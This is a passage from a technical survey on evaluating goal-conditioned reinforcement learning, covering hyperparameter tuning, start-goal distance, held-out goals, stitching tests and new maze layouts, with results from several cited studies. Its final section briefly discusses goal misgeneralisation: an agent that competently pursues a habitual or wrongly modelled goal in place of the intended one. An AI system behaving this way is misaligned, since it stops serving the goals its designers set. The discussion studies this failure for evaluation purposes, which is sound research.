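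Jeon and Lee's experiments with TD-*n* show that the best setting can depend on the goal. TD-*n* is a standard method that learns the value of a state partly from estimates for the state $n$ steps later. On the 4-by-6 button puzzle, success on the second pair was highest with $n = 10$, at 72%, and fell to 42% with $n = 100$. On the third pair, success rose from 13% with $n = 10$ to 74% with $n = 100$. The average over all five pairs was 37% with $n = 10$ and 51% with $n = 100$. OGBench's default goal for this puzzle is the second, and its documentation suggests using the default goals for tuning in the single-goal versions. A researcher who chose $n$ on that goal alone would pick 10, and average success over the five pairs would be 14 percentage points lower than with $n = 100$. Similarly, the best setting for these five pairs may be a poor choice for other goals.

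Choosing when to stop training can have a similar effect. Park and colleagues average the last three evaluations of each run and report 37% for QRL on D4RL's large maze with diverse data. Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported 52% for the same method and dataset, using the highest score from any evaluation during training. The highest score can't be lower than the average of the last three, though differences in the two groups' code may also account for part of the gap.

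Tuning also makes it risky to combine results from different papers, even when the test goals are identical. Park and colleagues report 86% for QRL in pointmaze-large with the navigate data, while Jeon and Lee report 7% for QRL in the same maze. Their results for IQL are almost identical, at 34%, and their results for IVL are close, so the gap for QRL is more likely to come from how each group set up or tuned it than from different pairs or data. If researchers tune a new method carefully and compare it with a badly tuned rival, the new method will score much higher, mostly because of the tuning. Park and colleagues guarded against this in their own comparison by tuning each method a similar amount.

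Researchers can avoid most of these problems by tuning on one random set of pairs and drawing a fresh set for the final test, once all the settings are fixed. Trying each of 100 fresh pairs once would take 100 episodes per policy, less than half the 250 that the usual protocol requires.

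## Distance between start and goal

The same goal can be much harder to reach from one start than from another. In the HIRO maze, an ant that starts at $(0,0)$ must go around the whole corridor to reach $(0,16)$, while an ant that starts at $(8,16)$ only has to walk 8 units straight ahead. A success map for one start can therefore be badly wrong for another, and an average over random start and goal pairs depends on how many of the journeys are short.

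### Three kinds of distance

Straight-line distance ignores walls. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that doesn't pass through a wall. Temporal distance is the number of steps the best possible policy would need to get from the start to the goal.

All three can disagree in one maze. Suppose the ant walks 0.1 units per step, except in the cell centred on $(16,8)$, which slopes upwards in the direction of increasing $y$ and halves the ant's speed on the way up. Treating the ant as a point gives these distances:

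| Journey | Straight-line | Geodesic | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ to $(16,0)$ | 16 units | 16 units | 160 steps |
| $(0,0)$ to $(0,16)$ | 16 units | 33 units | 413 steps |
| $(0,16)$ to $(0,0)$ | 16 units | 33 units | 333 steps |

The geodesic distance between the two ends of the corridor is 33 units, compared with 48 units along its middle, because the shortest path cuts across to the corners of the blocks. The distance is the same in both directions, but going uphill takes 80 more steps than going downhill.

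A tester with a map can compute geodesic distances with a standard shortest-path algorithm. Temporal distance is harder to obtain, because nobody knows how quickly the best policy would arrive. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that an algorithm can estimate from experience:

$$d(s,g) = \min_\pi \log \frac{p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid g)}{p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid s)}.$$

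Here $p_\gamma^\pi(g \mid s)$ measures how much time policy $\pi$ spends at $g$ after starting at $s$, with each later step discounted by a further factor of $\gamma < 1$. If the best path from $s$ to $g$ always takes $T$ steps, the denominator is $\gamma^T$ times the numerator, so the distance is $T \log(1/\gamma)$, which is proportional to the number of steps. Like QRL's estimates, this distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so going through an intermediate state is never shorter than going directly, but the distance from $g$ back to $s$ can differ from the distance from $s$ to $g$.

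### Goals at a fixed offset in a recorded trajectory

A tester can also control difficulty without a map by taking the start and goal from the same recorded trajectory. In *stable-worldmodel*, the tester picks a recorded state at step $t$ as the start and the state at step $t + \Delta$ as the goal. The recorded agent went from one to the other, so a failure can't be due to an unreachable goal. Increasing the offset $\Delta$ usually makes the test harder.

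But the offset is only an upper limit on the temporal distance, since the recorded agent may have wandered. If it walked in a straight line at one unit per step, a goal 25 steps later is 25 units away. If it chose a random direction at every step on an open floor, the goal is typically only about 5 units away, and an offset of 100 would increase that to only about 10.

The source of the trajectories can matter more than the offset. The platform's experiments use Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block around a flat surface, with $\Delta = 25$ and a limit of 50 steps. Three methods that plan with a learned model had the following success rates on trajectories from an expert and from a random policy:

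| Method | Expert trajectories | Random trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 51% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20% |
| PLDM | 78% | 51% |

All three had trained on expert data. A random policy probably doesn't get as far in 25 steps as an expert does, so greater distance is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers attribute the drop to states unlike those in the training data.

The planner in these experiments also looks exactly 25 steps ahead, so the recorded route to the goal always fits within a single plan. The scores therefore give little evidence about goals that require several plans in a row.

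A fixed-offset test leaves out every start and goal pair that no single trajectory connects. Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps in a small grid maze, and a single trajectory connected only 14% of all pairs. A fixed-offset test on these data would leave out the other 86%, whatever the offset.

### How training on far goals can harm near ones

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on far goals can make a policy worse even at reaching near goals, though such training seems natural if the test will include far goals.

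In an ordinary test, a far goal is difficult both because the journey is long and because the policy has to interpret a distant goal. Zhou and colleagues removed the second difficulty with an oracle planner, which knows an optimal route and always gives the policy a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead. They could then change only how far ahead the training goals lay, while keeping the task and the subgoal distance the same. Their main comparison averages over four of OGBench's robot-arm environments, three with cubes to move and one with a mixture of objects.

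Policies trained by behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, became much worse at following the nearby subgoals as their training goals got further away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also got worse, but by less, and how much depended on the training objective. Including some far goals did little harm if most training goals were near. Mixing in unrelated states from the dataset as goals hurt every algorithm, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that policies usually do best with training goals from later in the same trajectory.

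Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a far goal often gives little information about which action to take now. Suppose that in the recordings, a robot arm always places three cubes in their final positions, but in a random order. If the goal is the state a few steps ahead, with the gripper above the red cube, the policy can learn to move towards the red cube. If the goal is the final arrangement, all three first moves lead to it equally often. The near goal provides $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information about the first move, and the final arrangement provides none.

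In general, the mutual information between the current action $A_t$ and a future state can't increase as that state moves further into the future:

$$I(A_t; S_{t+k'} \mid S_t) \le I(A_t; S_{t+k} \mid S_t) \quad \text{for } k' > k.$$

This holds if the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state. The information strictly decreases when paths that began with different actions later merge, for example because the cubes end up in the same places or the agent corrects an earlier mistake. Reinforcement learning also gets information from its estimates of which actions reach the goal sooner, but this becomes less useful with distance because discounting makes the estimates for different actions nearly equal.

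The harm to near goals must come from how neural networks learn from a mixture of near and far goals, because the inequality alone doesn't explain it. A near goal is just as informative when the training data also include far ones, so a perfect learner would still use it. Part of the harm could come from training on too few near goals. If training goals come uniformly from the next 1,000 steps, only 2.5% of them are within 25 steps.

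Zhou and colleagues argue that the network learns to respond less to goals in general. To test this, they drew 1,024 random state and goal pairs at each of several distances and calculated how strongly the policy's action responded to tiny changes in the goal, as a share of its response to changes in the goal and the state together. The policies didn't try to reach these goals, so the test measures sensitivity to the goal, not success. As the training goals moved further away, the goal's share fell at every distance tested, including the shortest.

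They then tried to restore the lost sensitivity. An existing method, SAW, trains a policy for all goals partly by imitating a teacher that has trained only on near goals. Their version, S²AW, also makes the policy's actions respond to changes in the state as the teacher's do. The table shows success rates in two environments, both for moving a single cube while the others are present and for the five official goals:

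| Task | SAW | S²AW |
|---|---|---|
| three cubes present, move one | 18% | 74% |
| three cubes present, official goals | 4% | 30% |
| four cubes present, move one | 2% | 35% |
| four cubes present, official goals | 0% | 3% |

The official goals for four cubes don't include moving just one, so Zhou and colleagues added that task. Two methods almost always fail on the official goals, but one of them can often move a single cube and the other almost never can. Testing only the official goals would not have revealed this difference.

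A near-zero score on far goals also shows little about how bad the policy is at each stage. If a task has eight stages and the policy succeeds at each one independently 60% of the time, it completes the whole task less than 2% of the time. At 80% per stage, it completes the task 17% of the time. Testing the stages separately would show the difference with far fewer attempts.

### From near training goals to far test goals

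Myers and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a policy trains on near goals and is tested on far ones. They call success at this "horizon generalisation" and prove that it is possible in principle for a policy that is invariant to planning, meaning that it takes the same action for a far goal as for a suitable waypoint.

Suppose a goal-conditioned policy takes the same action for a goal as for a waypoint on the best route to it, and acts optimally whenever the start and goal are less than a distance $c$ apart. If a goal is less than $2c$ away, the best route to it has a waypoint less than $c$ from the start. The policy takes the right action for that waypoint, so it also takes the right action for the goal. It is therefore optimal up to $2c$, and repeating the argument extends this to $4c$, $8c$ and eventually the whole environment.

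The proof requires the policy to handle near goals everywhere, so it covers new combinations of starts and goals but not places the agent has never seen. Real policies also make errors that grow with distance. Myers and colleagues summarise these with a number $\eta$, the share of the success rate that remains when the distance doubles. If a policy always succeeds at distance $c_0$ and $\eta$ stays constant, its success rate after $n$ doublings is

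$$S(2^n c_0) = \eta^n.$$

In the small grid maze, contrastive networks that measured distance in a learned space had an $\eta$ of about 0.5. CMD-1, whose network always obeys the triangle inequality, had an $\eta$ of about 0.8. If these values held as the distance doubled three times, from 10 to 80 steps, success would fall to about 13% of its 10-step rate for the contrastive networks and about 51% for CMD-1.

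Myers and colleagues point out that the area under this worst-case success curve is infinite when $\eta$ is at least 0.5, and they describe such a policy as having infinite "reach". The term is easy to misread because the success rate on this curve still tends to zero as the distance grows. A poor policy can also have a high $\eta$. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time at 10 metres and 8% at 20 metres has an $\eta$ of 0.8, so a tester should report the success rate at near goals as well as $\eta$.

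They also trained simulated ants on an open floor with starts and goals at most 10 metres apart, then tested them at greater distances. Some methods kept part of their success beyond 10 metres, but none generalised perfectly. In a winding ant maze and with a humanoid robot, again training within 10 metres, they compared success at 5 metres with success at 10, 15 with 30, and 25 with 50. Only the last two comparisons are entirely outside the training range. CMD-1 generalised better than ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning in both environments.

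*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) found that reaching goals farther away than those in training also depends on the network's depth. The researchers trained contrastive policies in a U-shaped ant maze on start-goal pairs at most 3 units apart, then tested them on the three farthest goals, on the other side of the wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. Networks with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 layers did well and sometimes reached the hardest goal. The maze spans 6 units, so the test goals were at most about twice as far from the start as the training goals.

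In a related maze, where the ant first has to walk away from the goal, the researchers also plotted each network's estimates of how close different positions were to the goal. The 4-layer network seemed to rely on straight-line distance, rating positions near the start as close to the goal even though a wall was in the way. The 64-layer network's estimates followed the open route around the wall. A test on an open floor would not have revealed this difference, because straight-line and geodesic distances are the same there.

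Depth did not help in every setting. When a shallow network collected the data and explored poorly, a deep network learning from those data did about as badly as a shallow one, which is consistent with Myers and colleagues' requirement that near goals be covered everywhere. Deeper networks also brought little benefit in preliminary offline experiments on OGBench.

### Filtering out straight-line episodes

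Researchers who study robot navigation in buildings have dealt with easy start-goal pairs for years. In their PointNav (or PointGoal) task, the agent is given the coordinates of a target in a building it has never seen and has to reach that target. If nothing is in the way, the agent can turn towards the target and go straight to it.

*Habitat* (2019), a widely used simulation platform, measures the complexity of a start-goal pair by dividing the geodesic distance by the straight-line distance. The ratio is 1 for an unobstructed journey and about 2.1 for the journey from $(0,0)$ to $(0,16)$ in the HIRO maze. When generating pairs for Gibson, a collection of scanned buildings, *Habitat* randomly rejected about four in five of those with ratios between 1 and 1.1, which reduced their share from 37% to 10%.

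They report that all scores looked inflated without the filter. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of the near-straight pairs and 50% of the others. It would score 67% without the filter and about 55% with it.

The filter doesn't remove every easy pair. A simple program that turned towards the target and walked reached 23% of the targets in Gibson and 12% in the larger Matterport3D buildings. The best trained agent, which used a depth camera, reached 89% and 69%. Including such a program in a test is an easy way to find out how many of the pairs require any route-finding.

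How distance is measured also affects what counts as reaching the goal. Habitat requires the agent to stop within 0.2 metres of the target, measured along the shortest open path. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), a benchmark that combines several navigation tasks, uses straight-line distance for PointNav, so an agent could in principle succeed by stopping on the wrong side of a thin wall.

A path's length doesn't determine how large a detour it involves, so some later tests examine length and detours separately. *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM* (2020) adds one set of start-goal pairs with paths over 10 metres, averaging 13.5 metres compared with about 7 in the standard sets, and another with paths at least twice the straight-line distance. An agent that does badly only on the second set has trouble with detours rather than distance.

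*No RL, No Simulation* (2021) divides its test pairs into "straight" and "curved" ones, then divides each group by path length into 1.5–3, 3–5 and 5–10 metres. In a straight pair, the shortest path is less than 1.2 times the straight-line distance, and the agent's direction at the goal is within 45 degrees of its starting direction. Each of the six combinations has about 1,000 episodes, enough to keep the standard error of its success rate below 2 percentage points.

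Designers now control distance in training data as well. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a navigation model whose training set includes 174,000 goals with paths of 0.5–6 metres and 400,000 with paths of 6–10 metres, because the farther goals are often out of sight. *NavArena* (2026), which generates navigation tests automatically, accepts a start and goal only if the distance between them is within set limits and the goal can be reached without a collision.

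### Reporting success by distance band

The same approach works for AntMaze. The tester draws random starts and goals, computes the geodesic distance of each pair, and sorts the pairs into bands. Drawing the same number of pairs from every band is better than using the random pairs directly, because long journeys are rare among them. In the HIRO corridor, if the start and goal are in different cells and all such pairs are equally likely, the bands look like this:

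| Cells between start and goal, counting the last | Share of random pairs | Expected number in 300 random pairs | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 52% | 157 | 4.0 points |
| 3–4 | 33% | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 5–6 | 14% | 43 | 7.6 points |

With 100 pairs in each band, the standard error is at most 5 points in every band. The tester can still calculate the average over random pairs by weighting each band by its share of those pairs, just as for parts of a maze with unequal areas. The standard error of this average is at most 3.2 points, compared with 2.9 for 300 random pairs, so measuring long journeys more precisely makes the average only slightly less precise. Comparing bands whose distances differ by a factor of two also gives an estimate of $\eta$.

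These comparisons are fair only if the time limit is long enough for the agent to reach goals in the farthest band. Habitat allows 500 actions, and its longest paths, at 30 metres, take about 120 forward moves plus turns. With a much shorter limit, a slow but reliable agent would run out of time on distant goals and appear to have lost its way.

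## Goals kept out of training

The farthest goal in a maze may also be one that the agent has practised on thousands of times. To learn how a policy handles goals it has not practised on, a tester has to keep something out of training, and what the tester keeps out determines what success can show:

| Kept out of training | Example for the ant | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| single points inside trained areas | train on random points everywhere, test on other random points | the policy interpolates between nearby goals |
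| pairings of familiar starts and goals | train on journeys within each half of the maze, test on journeys between the halves | it can combine parts of different journeys |
| a whole region | never train on goals in the last two cells | what it learned elsewhere extends to new places |
| the layout or the dynamics | train in one maze, test in another or on a slippery floor | its skills don't depend on the details of one environment |

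A goal in any of these tests could be called "unseen", so the word alone tells a reader very little.

### Checking that a goal is new

When training has covered the same area, random test coordinates usually fall within the success radius of goals the agent has practised on, so they test only interpolation. A stricter rule counts a goal $g$ as held out only if no training goal lies within that radius:

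$$\min_{g' \in G_{\text{train}}} d(g, g') > \varepsilon.$$

Here $G_{\text{train}}$ has to include every goal used in a training update, not only those the agent was told to reach. Otherwise, hindsight relabelling can add held-out goals to training without anyone noticing. Suppose a tester never sends the ant to the cell centred on $(16,0)$, where the corridor first turns, and later uses that cell as the test goal. The ant still walks through it on the way to the far end. If each recorded walk covers the whole corridor at a steady speed, and the algorithm picks substitute goals uniformly from later in the walk, about 6% of the substitutes fall in that cell. With four substitutes for each original goal, about 5% of all training goals come from the held-out cell, or about 13 in a typical batch of 256.

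The tester can discard relabelled goals in the withheld cell but keep the trajectories that pass through it. The ant then passes through the cell in the training data but never has it as a goal. Discarding those trajectories as well makes the cell itself new to the ant, which is a much harder test. In a single corridor, it would also remove every trajectory from one side of the corner to the other.

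For a pairing of a start and a goal, the check is whether the two ever occur in that order within one trajectory. Many algorithms take some of their training goals at random from the whole dataset, so they combine almost every start with almost every goal. A withheld pair then appears in the updates even though no trajectory shows how to get from the start to the goal.

### New pairings of familiar places

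Two controllers could collect data in the HIRO maze, one walking only among the first four cells and the other only among the last four, so that they share the middle cell. Every cell would appear in the data, but no trajectory would go from one end to the other, however long the controllers walked.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, turned this situation into a precise test of stitching. If $\beta_h$ is the behaviour of controller $h$, a policy that imitates all the data at once is

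$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\, p(h \mid s),$$

where $p(h \mid s)$ is the probability that controller $h$ was the one that reached state $s$. This mixed policy can switch controllers in the shared cell and walk on to the far end. Ghugare and colleagues compare success on pairs that one controller connects with success on pairs that the mixed policy connects. They prove that the two sets of pairs can differ even with unlimited data, so ordinary guarantees about learning from larger samples don't apply.

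Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs used to test stitching in the D4RL mazes were already in the training data, because data collection and testing used similar start and goal areas. The recorded direction of travel also depended largely on position. In the top row of the smallest maze, the D4RL controller always moves right, so a policy can copy the correct direction there without using the goal. They therefore collected new data in the same mazes, with a point and an ant as the agent. Each controller stayed in its own region, with a small overlap between regions, and random starts and goals made it travel in both directions. They tested policies on two to six pairs per maze, each with its start and goal in different regions.

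Decision Transformer and RvS, two methods that imitate recorded actions, performed poorly on these pairs, although such methods had done very well on the original D4RL tasks. In the point mazes, ten times as much data barely helped Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. Both methods improved on five of the six tasks when the missing pairs were built artificially, by finding another trajectory that passed close to a training goal and using a later state from that trajectory as the new goal. This improvement is good evidence that the data already contained the necessary information.

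A policy can also succeed on a withheld pair for the wrong reason. In a toy problem with five states, three of ten transformers succeeded on the withheld pair, but only because they had learned to take the same first action regardless of the goal. When the data were changed so that the right first action depended on the goal, all ten failed. In a slightly larger problem, the same kind of change reduced successes from ten out of ten to none. A stitching test should therefore include at least two goals that require different actions from the same start.

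### Whether stitching needs temporal-difference learning

Monte Carlo methods, including contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), learn only from what happened later in the same trajectory. Temporal-difference methods update the estimated value of a state using the estimate for the next state. They are usually expected to stitch because, if two trajectories cross, information about a goal on one can reach earlier states on the other. But a robot with 29 state variables practically never returns to exactly the same state, so its trajectories don't cross.

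*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on a grid where the agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. In the paper's Quarters test, the agent trains on moving all the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent one. It then has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by making two of the moves it trained on in a row.

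With a single box on a 6-by-6 board, DQN, a standard temporal-difference method, was almost perfect on both the training task and the diagonal test task. The two Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the diagonal task than on the training task. DQN's advantage shrank as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes DQN never succeeded on the diagonal task.

The four-box test contains more than a new pairing, however. An agent that carries one box directly towards the diagonal quarter and leaves the others behind creates an arrangement that efficient training journeys never produce. Those journeys keep all the boxes within two adjacent quarters, and the share of arrangements that fit this description falls quickly:

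| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Within two adjacent quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% |

Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test "open" if a typical solution is likely to pass through unfamiliar states, and "closed" if the agent can stay among familiar ones. They confirmed that more of DQN's failures involved unfamiliar arrangements as the number of boxes increased. Quarters with four boxes is therefore a poor measure of stitching alone.

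Their second test, Few-to-Many, is closed. During training, some boxes start on their targets and the agent moves only the rest, but in the test it must move them all. After training on two boxes out of three, every method except a Monte Carlo version of DQN did nearly as well on the test as in training. The researchers attribute that method's failure to poor exploration. CRL also did well with four boxes after training on three. Temporal-difference learning is therefore unnecessary for this kind of stitching, though the one-box Quarters result suggests that it helps when two journeys have to be joined end to end. Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test for both types of method.

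That last result seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues' finding that deeper transformers stitched no better, but the experiments differ in many ways. The transformers imitated a fixed dataset from controllers confined to their own regions, while the box-moving agents learned values from 500 million steps of their own experience. Those agents could also have encountered the held-out task by accident during training. An exploring agent can pick up the box that is already on its target and put it somewhere else. Relabelling the resulting arrangement as the goal would give the agent an example of moving all three boxes. Counting such examples would show how new the test task was.

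### Withheld regions

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) raised the question of unseen goals for offline learning. In a later online experiment, described in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to push a block, or to pick it up and place it. They drew both horizontal coordinates of the goal from $[0, r]$ during training, which is one quadrant of the workspace, and from $[-r, r]$ during testing, which is the whole workspace.

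The paper compared CRL with its own method, ECRL, which builds rotational symmetry into the networks. If the scene and the goal turn by a multiple of 45 degrees, the horizontal part of ECRL's action turns with them. ECRL did better than CRL on both tasks, and its results varied less between training runs. Both methods did worse than when they trained on goals from the whole workspace.

A whole-workspace score mixes trained and withheld goals. Since a quarter of the test goals come from the training quadrant,

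$$J = \tfrac14 S_{\text{trained}} + \tfrac34 S_{\text{withheld}},$$

and a policy that learned nothing about the other three quadrants could still score 25%. A score of 70% could mean 100% in the trained quadrant and 60% elsewhere, or 70% everywhere. One figure caption in the paper describes the test goals as lying outside the training quadrant, which would avoid the problem, but the text describes the full range. Reporting the two success rates separately would settle the matter.

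Rotating the training quadrant by 90, 180 and 270 degrees covers the rest of the workspace, so ECRL starts with information that CRL has to learn. This is a legitimate way to generalise, and the results suggest that assuming rotational symmetry suits an open table. The same assumption could mislead an ant in a maze, because rotating the goal doesn't rotate the walls.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the three quadrants were withheld. Tangri and colleagues list random recorded states as the goals for updating the policy in their online experiments. If they used the same setting here, any place the block had been could become a training goal, even outside the training quadrant. The restriction would then apply to the goals the arm was given when it acted, but not to all the goals used to update its policy. A method that scattered the block more widely would also get more training on goals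 in the withheld quadrants.

### New tasks made from familiar parts

LeWM and DINO-WM plan with a world model, a learned model of how actions change the world, so in principle one model can be used to plan for any goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for goals unlike those in the training data.

The danger comes from training on experts, who tend to take the same action whenever they are in the same state. If the expert always takes action $\pi_E(z)$ in physical state $z$, and $T(z,a)$ is the true next state, a model can learn

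$$\hat T(z, a) = T(z, \pi_E(z)).$$

A model can ignore the action it receives and still make no errors on the expert data. In Push-T, for example, an expert far from the T-shaped block nearly always moves towards it. A model could learn that the pusher approaches the block, and then wrongly predict an approach when a planner evaluates moving away.

*AnyGoal* adds eight new tasks to four existing ones. The physics stays the same, and the positions, angles and actions are individually familiar from training, but they occur in unfamiliar combinations. Nam and colleagues checked separately that the values of each relevant quantity were familiar. Every quantity met their requirements, one of which was that at least 95% of its values in the new task fall where the training data were not unusually sparse.

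As in the *stable-worldmodel* experiments, each goal is the state recorded 25 steps after the start, and each attempt is limited to 50 steps. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the four groups of tasks. LeWM, SMWM and DINO-WM take images as input, while the predictor in the last column receives the true positions and angles. None of them trained on the new tasks.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | True state |
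|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push-T (trained)** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 93 |
| avoid the block and go to a corner | 27 | 85 | 11 | 100 |
| lay the block across the target, turned round | 46 | 32 | 41 | 71 |
| push the block away from the target | 57 | 51 | 42 | 81 |
| **Insert a peg (trained)** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 74 |
| move around the box without touching the peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 92 |
| extract the peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
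| **Move a cube (trained)** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 30 |
| move only the gripper | 7 | 75 | 89 | 95 |
| grip the cube by opposite edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 19 |

Compared with the corresponding training tasks, the true-state predictor does better on every new task that involves only free movement and worse on every new task that involves contact. Poor vision therefore can't be the only reason for failures in the contact tasks. In the block-avoiding task, LeWM's score falls by 57 points while the true-state predictor succeeds every time, so LeWM's difficulty there probably comes from how it represents the images.

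SMWM also works from images but keeps its full score when avoiding the block. Its training includes inferring which action led from one observation to the next, which may stop it from ignoring actions. It still does worse than LeWM when the block has to lie across the target. The two models tie on Push-T itself, so results on the original test don't show which is better at any of the new tasks.

The researchers also tested directly for the suspected shortcut. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the experts' behaviour was most uniform. One would expect this from a model that partly ignores its actions, though low sensitivity doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

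Changes in prediction error are a less reliable guide to success. When the block has to lie across the target, the true-state predictor's error over five steps is 476 times its error on Push-T, compared with 8 times for LeWM. The true-state predictor still succeeds much more often than LeWM because its error on Push-T was very small.

### New layouts

In *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026) extended OGBench with a generator of random mazes. They trained each method offline in one maze and tested it in five others without further training. Their method, USB+ATR, learns skills such as walking in one direction and makes each skill depend only on the parts of the state that affect how the body moves.

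An agent can't know the route through an unfamiliar maze, so the researchers gave each method 50,000 states sampled from the new one. For most methods, a planner linked neighbouring states into a graph, found the shortest path to the goal, and gave the policy a nearby point on that path to aim for. The table shows success rates in percent for ants trained on the "navigate" data:

| Method | Medium, training maze | Medium, new mazes | Large, training maze | Large, new mazes |
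|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 95.5 | 28.5 | 86.4 | 14.0 |
| HIQL | 95.0 | 5.0 | 88.4 | 2.2 |
| QRL | 89.1 | 0.4 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| USB+ATR | 83.8 | 75.7 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| GCIQL | 78.3 | 6.3 | 34.3 | 0.3 |
| HILP | 77.0 | 18.2 | 55.0 | 1.2 |

USB+ATR comes fourth in the training maze and first in the new ones, at both sizes. Its lead in the new mazes is far too large to be noise, but the comparison isn't entirely even. USB+ATR's graph links states that are close in its learned representation, whereas the graphs for CRL, HIQL, QRL and GCIQL use the raw state, which includes the ant's posture. Two ants in the same place can be far apart in the raw state if their legs are in different positions. A bad graph may therefore explain part of QRL's fall from 89.1% to 0.4%. Testing every policy with the same graph, based on position alone, would show how much of the fall is due to the graph.

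Policies sometimes score higher in new mazes than in their training maze. In the large point maze, GCIQL trained on the "stitch" data scored 34% in its training maze and almost 100% in the new ones. With the low-quality "explore" data, USB+ATR's ant scored 19% in the large training maze and 70% in the new ones. Since a policy can't have learned more about an unfamiliar maze than about its training maze, the new mazes must have been easier or the planner must have made up for weaknesses in the policies.

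In a second test, Abbasfar and colleagues kept the low-level skills fixed and trained a new upper controller in the new maze for 500,000 to 800,000 steps. This test transfers only the skills, because the controller learns the new layout. OPAL, which learns skills by imitating the data, reached 99% in the medium ant mazes with both the navigate and the stitch data, compared with 92% and 88% for USB+ATR. With the explore data, OPAL scored 2% and USB+ATR scored 85%. Which method transfers better therefore depends on the quality of the data as well as on the new maze.

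### Missing information or a poor algorithm

A policy may fail in a withheld region because the training data don't show which action is correct there. Suppose the recorded trajectories stop at a fork where both branches seem to lead towards the goal, but one is a dead end. The ant senses its own body and position but not the walls. The same data could have come from a maze with the left branch open or from one with the right branch open, so any algorithm would produce the same policy for both. If that policy goes left with probability $p$ and the ant has no time to turn back, the success rate is at most $p$ in the first maze and $1-p$ in the second, so no algorithm can average more than 50% over the two.

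This objection is weak against a closed stitching test, where the data contain every part of the journey. It is much stronger for withheld regions, unless the environment has a regularity, such as rotational symmetry, that the agent could have learned or been given. In new layouts, the agent needs information about the walls, so the 50,000 sampled states are a reasonable part of the test.

A tester can use several controls to separate the two explanations. The most basic is to confirm that the agent could reach each goal from its start within the time limit. *AnyGoal* does this by taking each start and goal from the same recording.

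A more informative control is a second policy trained with the same algorithm on all the goals. Suppose the two policies have these success rates:

| Training goals | Tested in trained regions | Tested in the withheld region |
|---|---|---|
| all regions | 90% | 70% |
| all except the withheld region | 92% | 45% |

The second policy scores 47 points lower in the withheld region than in the regions it trained on. A policy trained everywhere reaches 70% in the withheld region, 25 points higher than the second policy, so withholding accounts for 25 of the 47 points. Much of the rest comes from the region being harder. With 100 goals per score, the 25-point difference has a standard error of about 7. If both policies get the same total amount of training, the comparison slightly understates the effect of withholding, because the policy trained everywhere gets less practice per region.

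Tangri and colleagues trained both methods with and without the restriction on goals, so they could tell that the restriction hurt both. *AnyGoal* has no model trained on its new tasks to compare against. Its true-state predictor rules out vision as the reason for lower scores on those tasks, but it learned from the same expert recordings as the other models. Its score falls from 74% for inserting a peg to 17% for extracting one, and without that comparison, part of the drop could be because extraction is harder.

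Testers also need to control for the distance to withheld goals. If a tester withholds the last cell of the HIRO maze and always starts the ant at $(0,0)$, every withheld goal is farther away than every trained one, so the policy could fail because it does not generalise from near goals to far ones. The tester cannot correct for this in a single corridor with a fixed start, because each distance corresponds to only one place. If the starts vary, the tester can match each withheld goal with a trained goal that is equally far from its own start and requires a similar number of turns.

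When an environment has several similar regions, the tester can also withhold different regions from different policies. In the block-pushing task, the tester could train four policies, each on a different quadrant, and test all four on every quadrant. Each quadrant would then count as trained for one policy and withheld for the other three, so an unusually easy quadrant wouldn't bias the comparison between trained and withheld goals. This would require four times as much training as using a single policy.

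## Policies that pursue a habitual target instead of the given goal

A policy that scores zero on goals in a withheld region may be unable to get there, or it may walk competently somewhere else. Suppose we send two ants in the HIRO maze to $(16,16)$, the second corner of the corridor. One gets stuck on the way, while the other walks through the corner and stops at $(0,16)$, where it goes whatever goal it is given. Both fail every time, but more walking practice would help only the ant that gets stuck.

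An ant that always walks to $(0,16)$ shows goal misgeneralisation, whereas getting stuck is a capability failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term only when a system can achieve the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different one. The ant that walked through the corner meets this condition, since it is evidently able both to reach the corner and to stop.

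Fixing a policy's lack of competence can make its pursuit of the wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarded. Improving the model of the world usually makes the agent more competent, but if its model of the reward is wrong, the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong thing.

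### Telling the two failures apart

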